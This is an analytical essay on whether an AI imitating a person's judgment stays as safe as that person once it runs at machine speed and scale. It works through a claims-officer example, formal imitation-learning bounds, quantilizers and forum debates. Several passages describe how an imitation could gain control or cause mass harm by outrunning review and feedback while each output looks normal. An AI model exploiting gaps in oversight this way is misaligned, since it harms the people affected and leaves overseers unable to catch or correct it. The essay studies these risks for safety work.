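# Same outputs, different consequences: when an imitation of a person's judgment runs at machine speed and scale

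## What is claimed when an imitation is called as safe as the person it copies?

Imitation learning builds an AI system from records that each pair a situation with the action someone took in it. During training, the system receives one of these situations and assigns a probability to every possible action. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the system so that the action the person took gets slightly more probability next time. After many rounds, the system can forecast what the person would do in a situation that isn't in the records. The forecast becomes a decision when a computer acts on it. An imitation is a system used in this way to produce what a particular person, or a person of a given kind, would produce.

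In a 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, AI safety researcher Michael Cohen described one way to imitate people. A group of people in a house with a computer receive images, videos and audio files and respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything that reaches them between keystrokes is the situation. A learning algorithm fits a rule to the record, and when the fit is good enough, the engineers freeze the rule and run it without the people. Cohen thought that with a long enough record, running the imitation would be safe.

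For example, a claims officer at an insurance company might decide 50 claims a day and get 1 in 100 wrong. If she saw the same file on 100 different mornings, she might pay it on 95 and ask for more documents on 5. Those proportions are her *output distribution* for that file, meaning the probability of each output she could give in that situation. Her *policy* is the rule that assigns an output distribution to every situation she could meet. A situation includes what she knows about how her decision will be used, so she may read a file differently when she knows a supervisor will see it before the money is paid.

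Her *role* is the position in which her outputs take effect. It covers who else checks her decisions before they take effect (review), how fast and how often the company acts on them, and what she learns about the results of earlier decisions before she makes later ones (feedback). A good enough training process can copy the officer's output distribution and policy, but her role is set by the company, which chooses a new one for the imitation when it decides where to deploy it.

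### The argument and its versions

The perfect-imitation argument is the claim that an imitation with the same output distribution as a person is at least as safe as that person. Step by step:

1. People already accept the risk of letting a certain person do a certain job.
2. In every situation that comes up, the imitation gives each possible output with the same probability as that person would.
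3. A decider affects the world only through outputs. Whatever goes on in the officer's head, or in the machine, harms nobody until a decision comes out.
4. So any given harm is exactly as likely with the imitation as with the person.
5. So anyone who accepts the person should accept the imitation.

The argument is attractive because its standard is the person's own conduct, which people have long experience of. Nobody has to understand the inside of the machine or write down what good conduct is. The fourth step needs scrutiny because it assumes that the world responds to an output in the same way whoever produced it. This condition can be stated exactly in formal terms.

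A general version of the claim appeared on the forum LessWrong in November 2021, in a comment on evhub (2021), *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want of them, and the post proposed building a powerful system whose only goal is to produce the action that some safe process would produce. The commenter, johnswentworth, offered what they called a rough general argument that an AI that imitates humans may still be dangerous, but is "at least as safe as the humans it's imitating". By this argument, an imitation of alignment researchers has at least as good a chance of producing an aligned AI as the researchers themselves.

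The comment attaches two conditions. The system must do the kind of alignment research that the actual humans would do, and it must imitate them correctly. Relaxing either condition makes the argument riskier. HCH, an idealised arrangement in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who may consult further copies, is given as an example of relaxing the first. Johnswentworth expected HCH to be less safe and less capable than the same humans doing normal research.

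The first condition only partly specifies the imitation's role. It fixes the kind of work, but not how fast the work goes, how many copies do it, or whether anyone reads a result before someone else builds on it. The comment even counts one change of role as an advantage, arguing that the imitation's prospects are plausibly better than ours because the simulated humans "may have more time to solve the problem".

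Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a narrower claim more carefully. (Marcus Hutter is a researcher at Google DeepMind.) They argue only that an advanced imitation of humans would very likely not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well. They conclude that the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts catastrophe.

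Cohen and Hutter then use most of their paper to rebut six arguments to the contrary. In most of these, a subroutine in the system develops its own aims and takes control of the output. All six describe ways the system might stop behaving like a person. Cohen and Hutter have little need to discuss what happens if it keeps behaving exactly like a person in a position no person has held, because that is not the objection they set out to answer.

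In the forum discussion *imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, a critic named Matthew argued that no human has gained total control because no human has ever been able to, so the record is no evidence that humans are unwilling. Matthew thought that relying on a system's weakness for safety was unsound in the long run. A defender of the paper replied with its second reason, that anyone who endorses extinction endorses their own death and the deaths of their family and friends. That reply seems right, and it applies to a faster imitation better than the first reason does, because speed adds ability but has no obvious effect on willingness. But the reply only concerns extinction. It gives no assurance that an imitation won't lead an insurer to wrongly refuse thousands of claims or a laboratory to act on a mistaken research result.

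### Why anyone wants the copy

If an imitation is only as good as the person, an employer could keep the person. When this came up in the 2021 thread, evhub replied that the processes that might be both safe and powerful enough to be worth imitating are too inefficient to run directly. Two years earlier, in *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen had asked whether enough human-imitating agents could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, perhaps by policing the whole world. Cohen gave two reasons for optimism: the imitations could run much faster than a human thinks, and there could be very many of them.

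Another commenter on the 2021 post, Edouard Harris, turned the same hope into a thought experiment. Bob is a smart man whom everyone trusts to want the best for humanity. Suppose engineers could copy Bob's brain into software and run it at a million times normal speed. With one year left before somebody builds a general AI, they could give the simulated Bob a million subjective years to work out what to do. They don't have that technology, so they train a model on Bob's actions until it responds as he would, and speed that up instead. The model will be smart because Bob was, and trustworthy for the same reason, provided the training adds no new faults. Harris summed up the plan as taking a system that is trusted but impractically weak and "overclocking it but not otherwise affecting it", in the hope that it keeps the properties that earned the trust. Overclocking is running a computer chip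 faster than its maker intended.

Cohen gives two grounds for optimism, the imitation's speed and the number of copies, and both change the role of the person being imitated. Bob earned his reputation while thinking at ordinary human speed, among people who could answer back, and with time to sleep between ideas. Nobody has watched him think for a million years without interruption or police the world. The historical record in Cohen and Hutter's argument has the same limit, since it covers people who thought at ordinary speed and could be in only one place at a time. So the speed and number that make the imitation worth building also take it out of the conditions under which people learned to trust the original. A commenter on Cohen's post, shminux, had already worried that humans, and hence imitations of them, might not be safe in unusual circumstances. How a person would actually act in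 the new role is a separate question.

Harris expected the main objection to be that nobody is trustworthy enough to put through such a process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of optimistic alignment plans, joined the thread to say that his objection was different. He wrote that "The imitated Bobs are imperfect", and that if they scale up to do vast amounts of work, they kill you. He added that doing complicated enough things with even a faithful simulation of Bob would start to break it, because the same treatment would break the real Bob, but he thought such schemes would fail long before that point.

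### How close present imitations come

Current evidence supports his point about the copying. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the person and this "digital twin" new questions. Across 19 studies and 164 measured outcomes, the twin's answers correlated with the person's at about 0.20 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When scored by how close their answers were to the person's on the answer scale, the twins reached 0.748 out of 1, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers.

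Scores of that kind are high because most people's answers to a given question are fairly close to the average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separated the average from each person's departure from it. One of its four datasets came from asking about 2,000 people the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart, which made it possible to tell the stable part of a person's departures from noise. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz and dislikes cilantro. The language model recovered about a tenth of it, while the person's own earlier answers recovered 58%. In all four datasets, guessing the average answer for everybody scored better than the model.

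In a well-known earlier study, agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Ahn and colleagues point out that this comparison used the answers themselves, not their departures from the average, and that making the same prediction for everyone can score well on such measures.

Newer general-purpose models have since appeared, but greater general ability may not help a model follow individuals more closely. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did this less well than the older GPT-4.1, and in both cases where they could check, extra training on human answers made a model worse at following individuals. Building a model for the purpose does seem to help. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, which got 52% of individuals' withheld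 answers right, compared with 39 to 43% for the other models tested, though it still got nearly half wrong.

The imitation's distribution of outputs is wrong, as well as its single answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) matched 14,000 synthetic respondents one to one with real people in 28 European Social Survey countries. For the two models tested, the synthetic answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer of people who share a profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answer of the matched person. Asking the model again did not recover the individual's answers, and the variation between runs was about an eighth of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained.

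The results are no better for imitations of researchers, the case johnswentworth had in mind. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the papers of 217 AI researchers, gave models a researcher's earlier work, and asked them to approach a problem from that researcher's latest topic as the researcher would. Three senior doctoral students judged 100 attempts by GPT-5.1. They found that the researcher's way of thinking had carried over in 2 attempts, and that about half merely imitated the earlier papers.

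Failures like these can be hard to notice for someone who doesn't know the person being imitated. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) reports a small experiment in which five strangers chose an imitation's replies about as often as the real person's, or more often, while seven acquaintances chose the real person's replies most often. The people who test a commercial system before release usually don't know the person it imitates.

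The leading language models are not pure imitations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes them as reinforcement learners, systems trained to raise a reward score, with a penalty for straying too far from a "base policy" that only predicts. Perfect imitation of a given person is therefore a generous assumption. It is still worth making, because it prevents anyone from blaming a bad outcome on flaws in the copying and expecting better training to fix it. Any trouble that remains with a perfect copy must come from the deployment.

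### The claims officer, a thousand times over

Suppose the insurer obtains a perfect imitation of its claims officer. For every file, the imitation is exactly as likely as she is to reach each possible decision, and like her it is wrong in 1 case out of 100. She decides 50 claims a day, and the insurer has the imitation decide 50,000.

| | Officer | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided per working day | 50 | 50,000 |
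| Share decided wrongly | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Wrong decisions per working day, on average | 0.5 | 500 |
| Time to reach 125 wrong decisions, on average | 250 working days | a quarter of a day |

If a working year is 250 days, the imitation has made as many mistakes by mid-morning as the officer makes in a year.

The number of mistakes by itself proves very little. A claimant whose file goes to the imitation faces the same 1 in 100 chance of a wrong decision as before, so the perfect-imitation argument is correct on that point. The insurer also gets 49,500 right decisions a day. If somebody had to decide all those claims anyway, a thousand officers of equal skill would make 500 mistakes a day between them, and few people would call that a new kind of danger. Anyone who objects to the imitation has to identify a difference between the two arrangements other than the error rate and the volume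 of work.

The insurer built its supervision, complaints desk and payment schedule around people who each decide 50 claims a day. A thousand officers would also bring a thousand separate judgments and many supervisors. None of this is in the officer's output distribution, so even a flawless copy of her does not reproduce it.

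## When do identical outputs guarantee identical results?

In formal work on imitation, the *environment* is whatever receives an output and returns a result. The claims officer's environment includes the claimants, her supervisor, the payments system and the complaints desk. If an imitation has her policy and works in the same environment, every possible result is exactly as likely with the imitation as with her. The guarantee requires both conditions, and better training can provide only the matching policy.

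### The proof for one decision

Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that a decider gives output $a$, and let $\mu(B \mid a)$ be the probability that this output leads to some harm $B$. The total chance of harm adds up the routes to it:

$$P(B) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\mu(B \mid a)$$

The sum depends only on $\pi$ and $\mu$. If the person and the imitation have the same $\pi$ and the same $\mu$, they therefore have the same $P(B)$, which is enough to prove the perfect-imitation argument.

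Now suppose the copy is slightly off. Write $\pi^d$ for the person (the "demonstrator" in this literature) and $\pi^i$ for the imitation. In a shared environment, the chances of harm differ by

$$P^i(B) - P^d(B) = \sum_a \big(\pi^i(a) - \pi^d(a)\big)\,\mu(B \mid a)$$

Since $\mu(B \mid a)$ lies between 0 and 1, the difference is largest when every output the imitation gives too often always does harm and every other output never does. So the difference can't exceed the total extra probability on the outputs the imitation gives too often, which is called the total variation distance. If the officer pays a certain claim 95 times in 100, the imitation pays it 94 times, and both ask for documents otherwise, the distance is 0.01. No result of that decision can be more than one percentage point more likely with the imitation.

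A similar argument covers a long run of decisions. If the officer and the imitation work in identical worlds, and their outputs are never more than a distance $\varepsilon$ apart in any situation, we can match their random choices so that they give the same output with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ each time. As long as their outputs have matched so far, the environment can send both of them the same results. The chance that their outputs have differed by decision $T$ is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$, and no result can differ in probability by more than that. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 10,000 and a day of 50 claims, the limit is 0.005.

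This calculation requires the imitation to be accurate in every situation, but training records cover only the situations the officer gets into. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, recount an older result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell for this case. If the imitation errs at rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations the person reaches, the bound on its errors over $T$ steps is $T^2\varepsilon$, because one early mistake can lead it into unfamiliar situations where it gets every later step wrong. For the 50 claims, a 0.005 chance of making a first mistake, multiplied by up to 50 mistakes, gives an average of up to 0.25 mistakes.

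Foster and colleagues found a different bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), which *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) restates. It applies to a person who always gives the same output in the same situation. Let $J$ be the average total reward that a policy earns, $R$ the most reward that any run can offer, and $\mathbb{P}$ the distribution over whole interactions, with all their situations and actions. Then

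$$J(\pi^d) - J(\pi^i) \le 4R \cdot D_{H}^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^i}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^d}\big)$$

where $D_H^2$, the squared Hellinger distance, is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. An imitation whose whole interactions look like the person's earns nearly what the person earns. But both values of $J$ come from the same environment and the same reward, so the theorem has no term for a change in either.

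### The same outputs under a different reviewer

Suppose the officer's supervisor stops 90% of her wrong decisions before they take effect (an invented figure), and nobody checks the imitation. The officer and the imitation make the same decisions, and 1 in 100 is wrong. The officer's errors then do harm in $0.01 \times 0.1$, or 1 in 1,000, of her decisions, while the imitation's do harm in 1 in 100. The imitation therefore does ten times as much harm per decision, even as a single copy running at the officer's speed.

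With two environments, $\mu^d$ for the person and $\mu^i$ for the imitation, the difference in the chance of harm splits into two parts:

$$P^i(B) - P^d(B) = \underbrace{\sum_a \big(\pi^i(a) - \pi^d(a)\big)\,\mu^i(B \mid a)}_{\text{error in the copying}} + \underbrace{\sum_a \pi^d(a)\,\big(\mu^i(B \mid a) - \mu^d(B \mid a)\big)}_{\text{change of role}}$$

Perfect copying reduces the part of the gap due to copying to zero but doesn't affect the part due to the change of role. In the example, that second part is $0.01 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.009$, which is the whole gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

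Copying a better officer would not close the gap either. If she were wrong in only 1 case out of 1,000, both rates of harm would fall tenfold, and the unreviewed imitation's rate would still be ten times the reviewed officer's. To match the reviewed officer's rate, the imitation would have to make errors a tenth as often as she does, and then it would no longer be an imitation of her.

A defender of the perfect-imitation argument could count the officer and her supervisor as one decider, instead of treating the supervisor as part of the environment. A perfect imitation of the pair, trained on the decisions that left the office after the check, would be wrong in 1 case out of 1,000. I think this works for any check completed before the training record was made, but it can't capture a complaint that arrives a month later or a court order for the insurer to pay, because those are responses to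 decisions that have already gone out.

### A guarantee for rare disasters

Total variation is a poor tool for limiting the risk of rare disasters. An imitation within 0.001 of the officer might raise an event's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand without breaking the bound. Cohen and colleagues point out that a rise from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. They add that if a person's policy gives an event zero probability, "there might be an arbitrarily good reason for that". They wanted a guarantee that events that are very unlikely with the person stay unlikely with the imitation.

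They also wanted the guarantee to hold in a world that never restarts. Earlier proofs assumed repeated attempts from the same starting point. But a sales representative who upsets a client by email can't start the relationship over, and neither can an insurer that mishandles a claim.

In their setup, either the person or the imitator chooses an action $a_t$ at each step $t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$. The marker $q_t$ is 1 if the person chose and 0 if the imitator did. The history $h_{<t}$ contains everything before step $t$, including the markers. A policy $\pi(q_t a_t \mid h_{<t})$ gives probabilities for who chooses next and which action they take, and an environment $\mu(o_t \mid h_{<t} q_t a_t)$ gives probabilities for the observation that follows. Both may depend on the whole history.

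The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies that the person might be following, each with a starting weight. It shifts weight towards the candidates that best predicted what the person did. At each step it considers a top set of candidates. A candidate is in this set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all the candidates ranked at or above it, where $\alpha$ is a parameter. For each action, the imitator then uses the *lowest* probability that any candidate in the top set gives.

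Suppose two candidates remain in the top set for a claim. One pays with probability 0.95 and asks for documents with probability 0.05; the other pays with probability 0.90 and asks with probability 0.10. The imitator pays with probability 0.90 and asks for documents with probability 0.05. It hands the file to the officer with the remaining probability of 0.05, and does so less often as it learns.

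The guarantee requires the person's true policy to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. It also requires the true policy to stay in the top set forever, an event they call $E$. The probability of $E$ is at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true policy's starting weight, so setting $\alpha$ to a hundredth of $w$ makes $E$ at least 99% likely.

Their Definition 11 matters most here. An environment is *fair* if $\mu(\cdot \mid h_{<t} q_t a_t)$ is not a function of $q_k$ for any $k \le t$. In other words, the probabilities of what comes back don't depend on who made the current decision or any earlier one. Similarly, the person's policy is fair if it doesn't depend on who made the earlier decisions. An officer who worked differently after learning that a machine had handled the previous file would not have a fair policy.

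In the toy example, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits if the record of recommendations fits some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. This environment is fair because clients judge only the recommendations. It would be unfair if a client forgave odd choices from the agent but not from a machine. In 20 runs in which the imitator made most of the recommendations, no client quit.

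For fair environments and fair people, Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds. Theorem 4 concerns the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. To compute it, take each history the imitator might produce, find how many times likelier it is with the imitator than with the person, and average the logarithm of that ratio. Over the first $t$ steps, with $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions and $\alpha < w$,

$$\mathrm{KL}_t\Big(P_\mu^{\pi^i}(\cdot \mid E)\,\Big\|\,P_\mu^{\pi^d}(\cdot \mid E)\Big) \le \frac{\alpha^{-1}|\mathcal{A}|^{1/3}(24w^{-1}+12)^{1/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}\,t^{2/3} - \log(1-\alpha/w)$$

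The main term grows as $t^{2/3}$, so a thousand times as many steps multiplies it by only a hundred, and the divergence per step shrinks towards zero. Because the average is taken over the imitator's histories, the bound allows some events that only the person would cause, but none that only the imitator would.

Theorem 5 is the one about disasters. Let $B$ be a bad event within the first $t$ steps, let $p$ be its probability when the person makes all the decisions, and let $s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}(24w^{-1}+12)$. Then

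$$P_\mu^{\pi^i}(B \cap E) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $p$ does, so an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person is also unlikely with the imitator.

However, the bound falls very slowly as $p$ shrinks. For a day of 50 claims with two possible actions, a starting weight of one half on the officer's true policy, and $\alpha$ at 0.005, $s$ is 960 million. The bound then rules nothing out until $p$ is smaller than about 1 in $10^{5800}$, when it drops below 1. The real imitator may do much better than its bound. Theorem 5 proves that such a guarantee can exist in a world without restarts, but no insurer could use it to set a safety margin.

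### Where the proof needs a fair environment

Both theorems rest on one inequality. While the true policy is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with more than the person's probability, because it uses the lowest figure on offer. It may also take the action by handing the choice to the person, which it does with some probability $\theta$. Altogether,

$$\pi^i(a \mid h_{<t}) \le (1+\theta)\,\pi^d(a \mid h_{<t})$$

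The ratio for a whole history is the product of these ratios over all its steps. The environment's probabilities cancel because the environment is fair, meaning it responds to an action the same way whether the imitator or the person takes it. In an unfair environment, each step keeps an extra factor, which is the probability of the environment's response to the imitator's action divided by the probability of that response to the same action from the person.

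In the insurance example, that factor is 10 for every wrong decision that takes effect. Suppose the errors are independent and the insurer can absorb one or two bad payments in a row but not three. With the reviewed officer, the probability that all three decisions in a given run are wrong is $0.001^3$, or one in a billion. With the unreviewed imitation, it is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. Three wrong decisions in a row are therefore a thousand times as likely with the imitation, even though the copy is perfect, so $\theta$ is zero and the theorem's own factors all equal 1.

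Cohen and colleagues say the purpose of imitation is for events to unfold as they would have with the person. This is impossible if the environment treats the person and the imitation differently, and then "it's unclear what imitation accomplishes". Their mathematics assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that it treats the two alike, but they don't investigate whether real institutions meet this condition. Most of the dispute over the perfect-imitation argument is about whether they do.

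### Three premises in the setup

Fairness is the only stated premise, but the setup also assumes that there is an observation between each action and the next, and that there is only one imitation. An employer can break any one of these three premises without breaking the other two.

As in the tenfold example, the insurer can break only fairness by running one imitation at 50 claims a day, letting complaints come back as before, and telling the supervisor not to read the imitation's files.

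Timing is easier to miss, because the steps in the formal work count decisions, not hours. An observation can be blank, so the setup can represent a delay, but only one that lasts the same number of decisions for both deciders. Suppose complaints take 20 working days to arrive. By then the officer has decided another 1,000 claims, and an imitation that decides 50,000 a day has decided another million. Even if the supervisor is equally strict with both, the complaints desk is equally slow, and the imitation has copied exactly what the officer would do on hearing of a mistake, the first complaints still arrive after it has made a million more decisions. Strictly speaking, this also makes $\mu$ unfair, because what comes back by a given step now depends on who is deciding. But nobody at the company has treated the imitation's decisions differently, so an auditor who looked only for unequal treatment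 would find none.

Finally, the insurer could run 1,000 copies at the officer's own pace, each in its own office with its own supervisor and the usual delays. If the offices don't affect one another, each copy's history has the same distribution as the officer's, and the theorems hold for each copy. They don't cover an event like every office refusing the same kind of valid claim on the same morning, because that event isn't part of any single history, and its probability can't be worked out from one officer's record. If the offices do affect one another, each copy's environment contains 999 other copies in place of the officer's colleagues, who had judgments of their own.

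### Quantilizers rest on the same condition

A looser bound would tolerate some departure from the person, and so perhaps from the person's role. The best-known candidate is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions, such as those a human might take, and ranks them by how well they are expected to serve a stated goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q$ at 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what a human might do, and with $q$ at 1, it simply imitates the human.

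Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property behind Taylor's guarantee. If $D(a)$ is the human's probability for an action and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's, then $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$, because cutting the list down to a fraction $q$ can raise the probability of whatever remains by at most $1/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

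$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the human distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound is appealing because it holds even when nobody knows what the harm is, and people usually can't list everything they would mind an AI system doing.

However, the bound uses the same $c$ for both deciders, which assumes they act in the same environment, because an action's cost depends on what happens after it. If the reviewer makes the officer's errors a tenth as costly as the same errors from an unreviewed machine, the bound relative to the officer's actual record becomes $10/q$. A 0.1-quantilizer could then cost 100 times what she costs, and pure imitation 10 times. If the reviewer *always* catches some mistake, that mistake costs nothing when the officer makes it but still costs the insurer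 when an unreviewed machine does, so no multiple of the officer's cost for that mistake can bound the machine's.

Carey's version makes it easier to see where an employer would go wrong. A person's demonstrations are "$k$-adequate" if the unstated part of the reward averages at least $-k$ over the person's actions. The guarantees for an imitator and for a quantilizer depend on $k$. Suppose each wrong decision that takes effect costs the insurer $1,000. The insurer would calculate an average loss of $1 per decision from the officer's record and set $k$ to 1. Without the reviewer, the same decisions would lose an average of $10 each, so $k$ should be 10.

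Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games. They did better than systems trained only to maximise a flawed score, though in two of the games they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Human players supplied the demonstrations by playing the games, so people and machines faced the same rules, as is typical of experiments on imitation. Good results in a simulator are therefore no evidence about what happens when the person had a reviewer and the machine imitating them doesn't.

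Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI notes. If the system quantilizes each of $n$ decisions separately, a harm that depends on all of them together can grow by a factor of $1/q^n$, which is 1,000 for three decisions at $q = 0.1$. Pure imitation avoids this growth because $q = 1$ keeps the factor at 1, but only in a fair environment, as the three bad payments showed.

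### Does the condition undermine the case for existential safety?

Cohen and Hutter reason that because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, a good imitation of a human won't either.

Gaining control is a result, however, and results depend on both the policy and its environment. So far, $P(B)$ has been zero for people in the roles that people have held. Inferring the same for an imitation is sound if it will be in a similar position, or if gaining control requires outputs that no person would give. Otherwise, the imitation might send only messages that the person it imitates would have sent, and gain control because it sent a million times as many before anyone could respond. A judge who compared its outputs with the person's one at a time would find nothing wrong, and training that rewards matching outputs wouldn't penalize this either.

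Michael Cohen co-wrote both papers. The 2022 paper states the missing premise, but the preprint of the 2025 argument doesn't include it.

Matthew Barnett, the critic in the forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter, reached a similar conclusion without the formalism. Barnett still agreed that imitation learning is probably safe, but because it is unlikely to give AI systems godlike powers. This amounts to expecting the environment to limit the imitation as it has limited people. Vasco Grilo, who defended the paper, similarly predicted that the environment would contain many imitations, which would limit one another because none would become overwhelmingly powerful overnight.

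Cohen and Hutter could give a better reply, one that holds in any environment and at any speed. Suppose that every route to a disaster requires some output that the person would never give in any situation. Each route then has probability zero under the person's policy, and so also under a perfect copy's. Elsewhere in the paper, Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about a system that imitates a human author writing a story about an AI that takes over the world. They argue that even if the character's actions were connected to the internet, the real world would be safe, because humans can't come up with a plan that works.

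If the chance of such an output is tiny but not zero, the number of decisions matters again. At one in a trillion per decision, an officer who decides 500,000 claims in a 40-year career has at most a 1 in 2 million chance of ever producing one. An imitation that decides 500 million claims in the same time has up to a 1 in 2,000 chance. But taking over the world would presumably require a long series of such outputs, which is far less likely than a single one.

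The strength of this reply depends on why people wouldn't give the outputs. If they can't work out how to take over the world, the evidence again comes from people with ordinary lifespans, and is weak evidence about a copy of Bob with a million years to think. If they wouldn't want the result, the reply is stronger, but more so for extinction than for control. Barnett was "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people wouldn't want human extinction, but insisted that this was an extrapolation. Barnett trusted people much less with wealth, and would have been surprised if fewer than 10% wanted to take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could. Grilo thought very few would want to. Neither had data. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, added that some extremists do call for mass death, so the result depends heavily on whom the engineers choose to copy.

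I think a faithful imitation of an ordinary decent person is unlikely to seize the world and then let everyone die, because it would eventually have to give outputs that such a person wouldn't give at any speed. The appeal to history adds little to this argument. The argument also doesn't cover slow losses of control in which every step is ordinary. Barnett, for example, expected humans to become a shrinking part of a world increasingly made up of AI systems, and compared their position to that of hunter-gatherers facing industrial societies.

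The insurer has the same ordinary kind of problem. The officer herself sometimes wrongly refuses a claim, so the imitation can wrongly refuse thousands without doing anything she hasn't already done. The only protection is therefore how the company handles each wrong refusal.

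## Would a faithful copy take more care in its new role?

The claims officer would handle a file differently depending on what the company planned to do with her answer. Suppose a storm floods a district and 50,000 policyholders send in nearly identical claims. The insurer hands her one file and says it will apply her answer to all 50,000 that afternoon. She would probably reread the policy wording, ask how alike the claims are, or refuse to decide alone. A perfect imitation of her decision policy would do the same, because a decision policy covers every situation, and what the decider knows about how the output will be used is part of the situation. So a defender of the perfect-imitation argument can reply that the objection leaves out her reaction to the new role.

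Her reaction makes financial sense too. Suppose, as before, that a wrong decision costs the insurer $1,000 and that she gets 1 in 100 wrong, and now suppose an extra hour of checking would halve her error rate. On a single claim the hour would save $5 on average, so she doesn't spend it, but on 50,000 claims it would save $250,000.

The unreviewed imitation would have to err a tenth as often as the officer does at her desk to match her reviewed work. A faithful copy could meet that standard if she would also err a tenth as often when she knew nobody would check her. Nobody has measured whether she would, and the copy would take the same extra care only if its training had captured it.

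### Recorded outputs and policy

Let $\pi(a \mid x, r)$ be the probability that she gives output $a$ for file $x$ when she knows the facts $r$ about her role. Twenty years at 50 claims a day leave 250,000 records, and $r$ is the same in all of them, because she always sat at the same desk with the same supervisor. Here are two policies that fit those records equally well, with invented figures for one typical file:

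| | Pay | Ask for documents | Hold the batch for a second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful policy, ordinary day | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Habitual policy, ordinary day | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Careful policy, bulk run | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Habitual policy, bulk run | 95% | 5% | 0% |

The officer follows the careful policy. An imitation can copy all her recorded outputs without copying that policy. If it follows the habitual policy instead, it matches her decisions in every recorded case but decides differently from her on the first bulk run.

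More records of the same kind don't help. Let $w(\pi)$ be the weight that a learner gives a candidate policy before seeing any records. By Bayes' rule, the records change the odds between the careful policy $\pi^c$ and the habitual policy $\pi^h$ only through the probabilities that the two gave to what she did:

$$\frac{w(\pi^c \mid \text{records})}{w(\pi^h \mid \text{records})} = \frac{w(\pi^c)}{w(\pi^h)} \prod_k \frac{\pi^c(a_k \mid x_k, r)}{\pi^h(a_k \mid x_k, r)}$$

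Every factor in the product is 1, so the odds haven't changed after 250,000 files. Cohen and colleagues use the same step in their work on reward-trained systems. For every candidate model of a trusted person, they construct a twin that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event and quite different ones afterward. A learner that has never seen the event can't rule the twin out, even if the person would never behave as the twin predicts.

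The starting odds therefore determine the result, and they are commonly set to favour simple rules. In the version that Cohen and colleagues study, each extra bit in the program that computes a policy halves the policy's starting weight. If the special clause about bulk runs takes 20 bits, the careful policy starts with about a millionth of the weight of the policy without it. But if the records show that the officer always spent longer on larger claims, the shortest rule that fits them may be "check more when more money is at stake", which covers a bulk run without any special clause. A few hundred records in which the stakes vary could be more useful than another decade of routine files.

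The insurer also can't expect to have seen everything eventually. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, however long the record grows. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The usual remedy is to collect records from the new role. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels each situation it reached with the correct action, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. The insurer could stage bulk runs and ask the officer what she would do in each. This would quickly distinguish the two policies, because even one "hold" would rule out the habitual one. However, she would know that no money was moving, so her labels would record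 what she expects of herself, which may be more careful than what she would do on a busy afternoon.

An imitation can also ask the officer for her decision while it is running. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator does this when the candidate policies it considers plausible disagree. In the bulk run, it would pay with probability 0.10, ask for documents with probability 0.05, and ask the officer with probability 0.85. In their travel-agency example, the imitator consulted the agent about 487 times in 32,768 steps.

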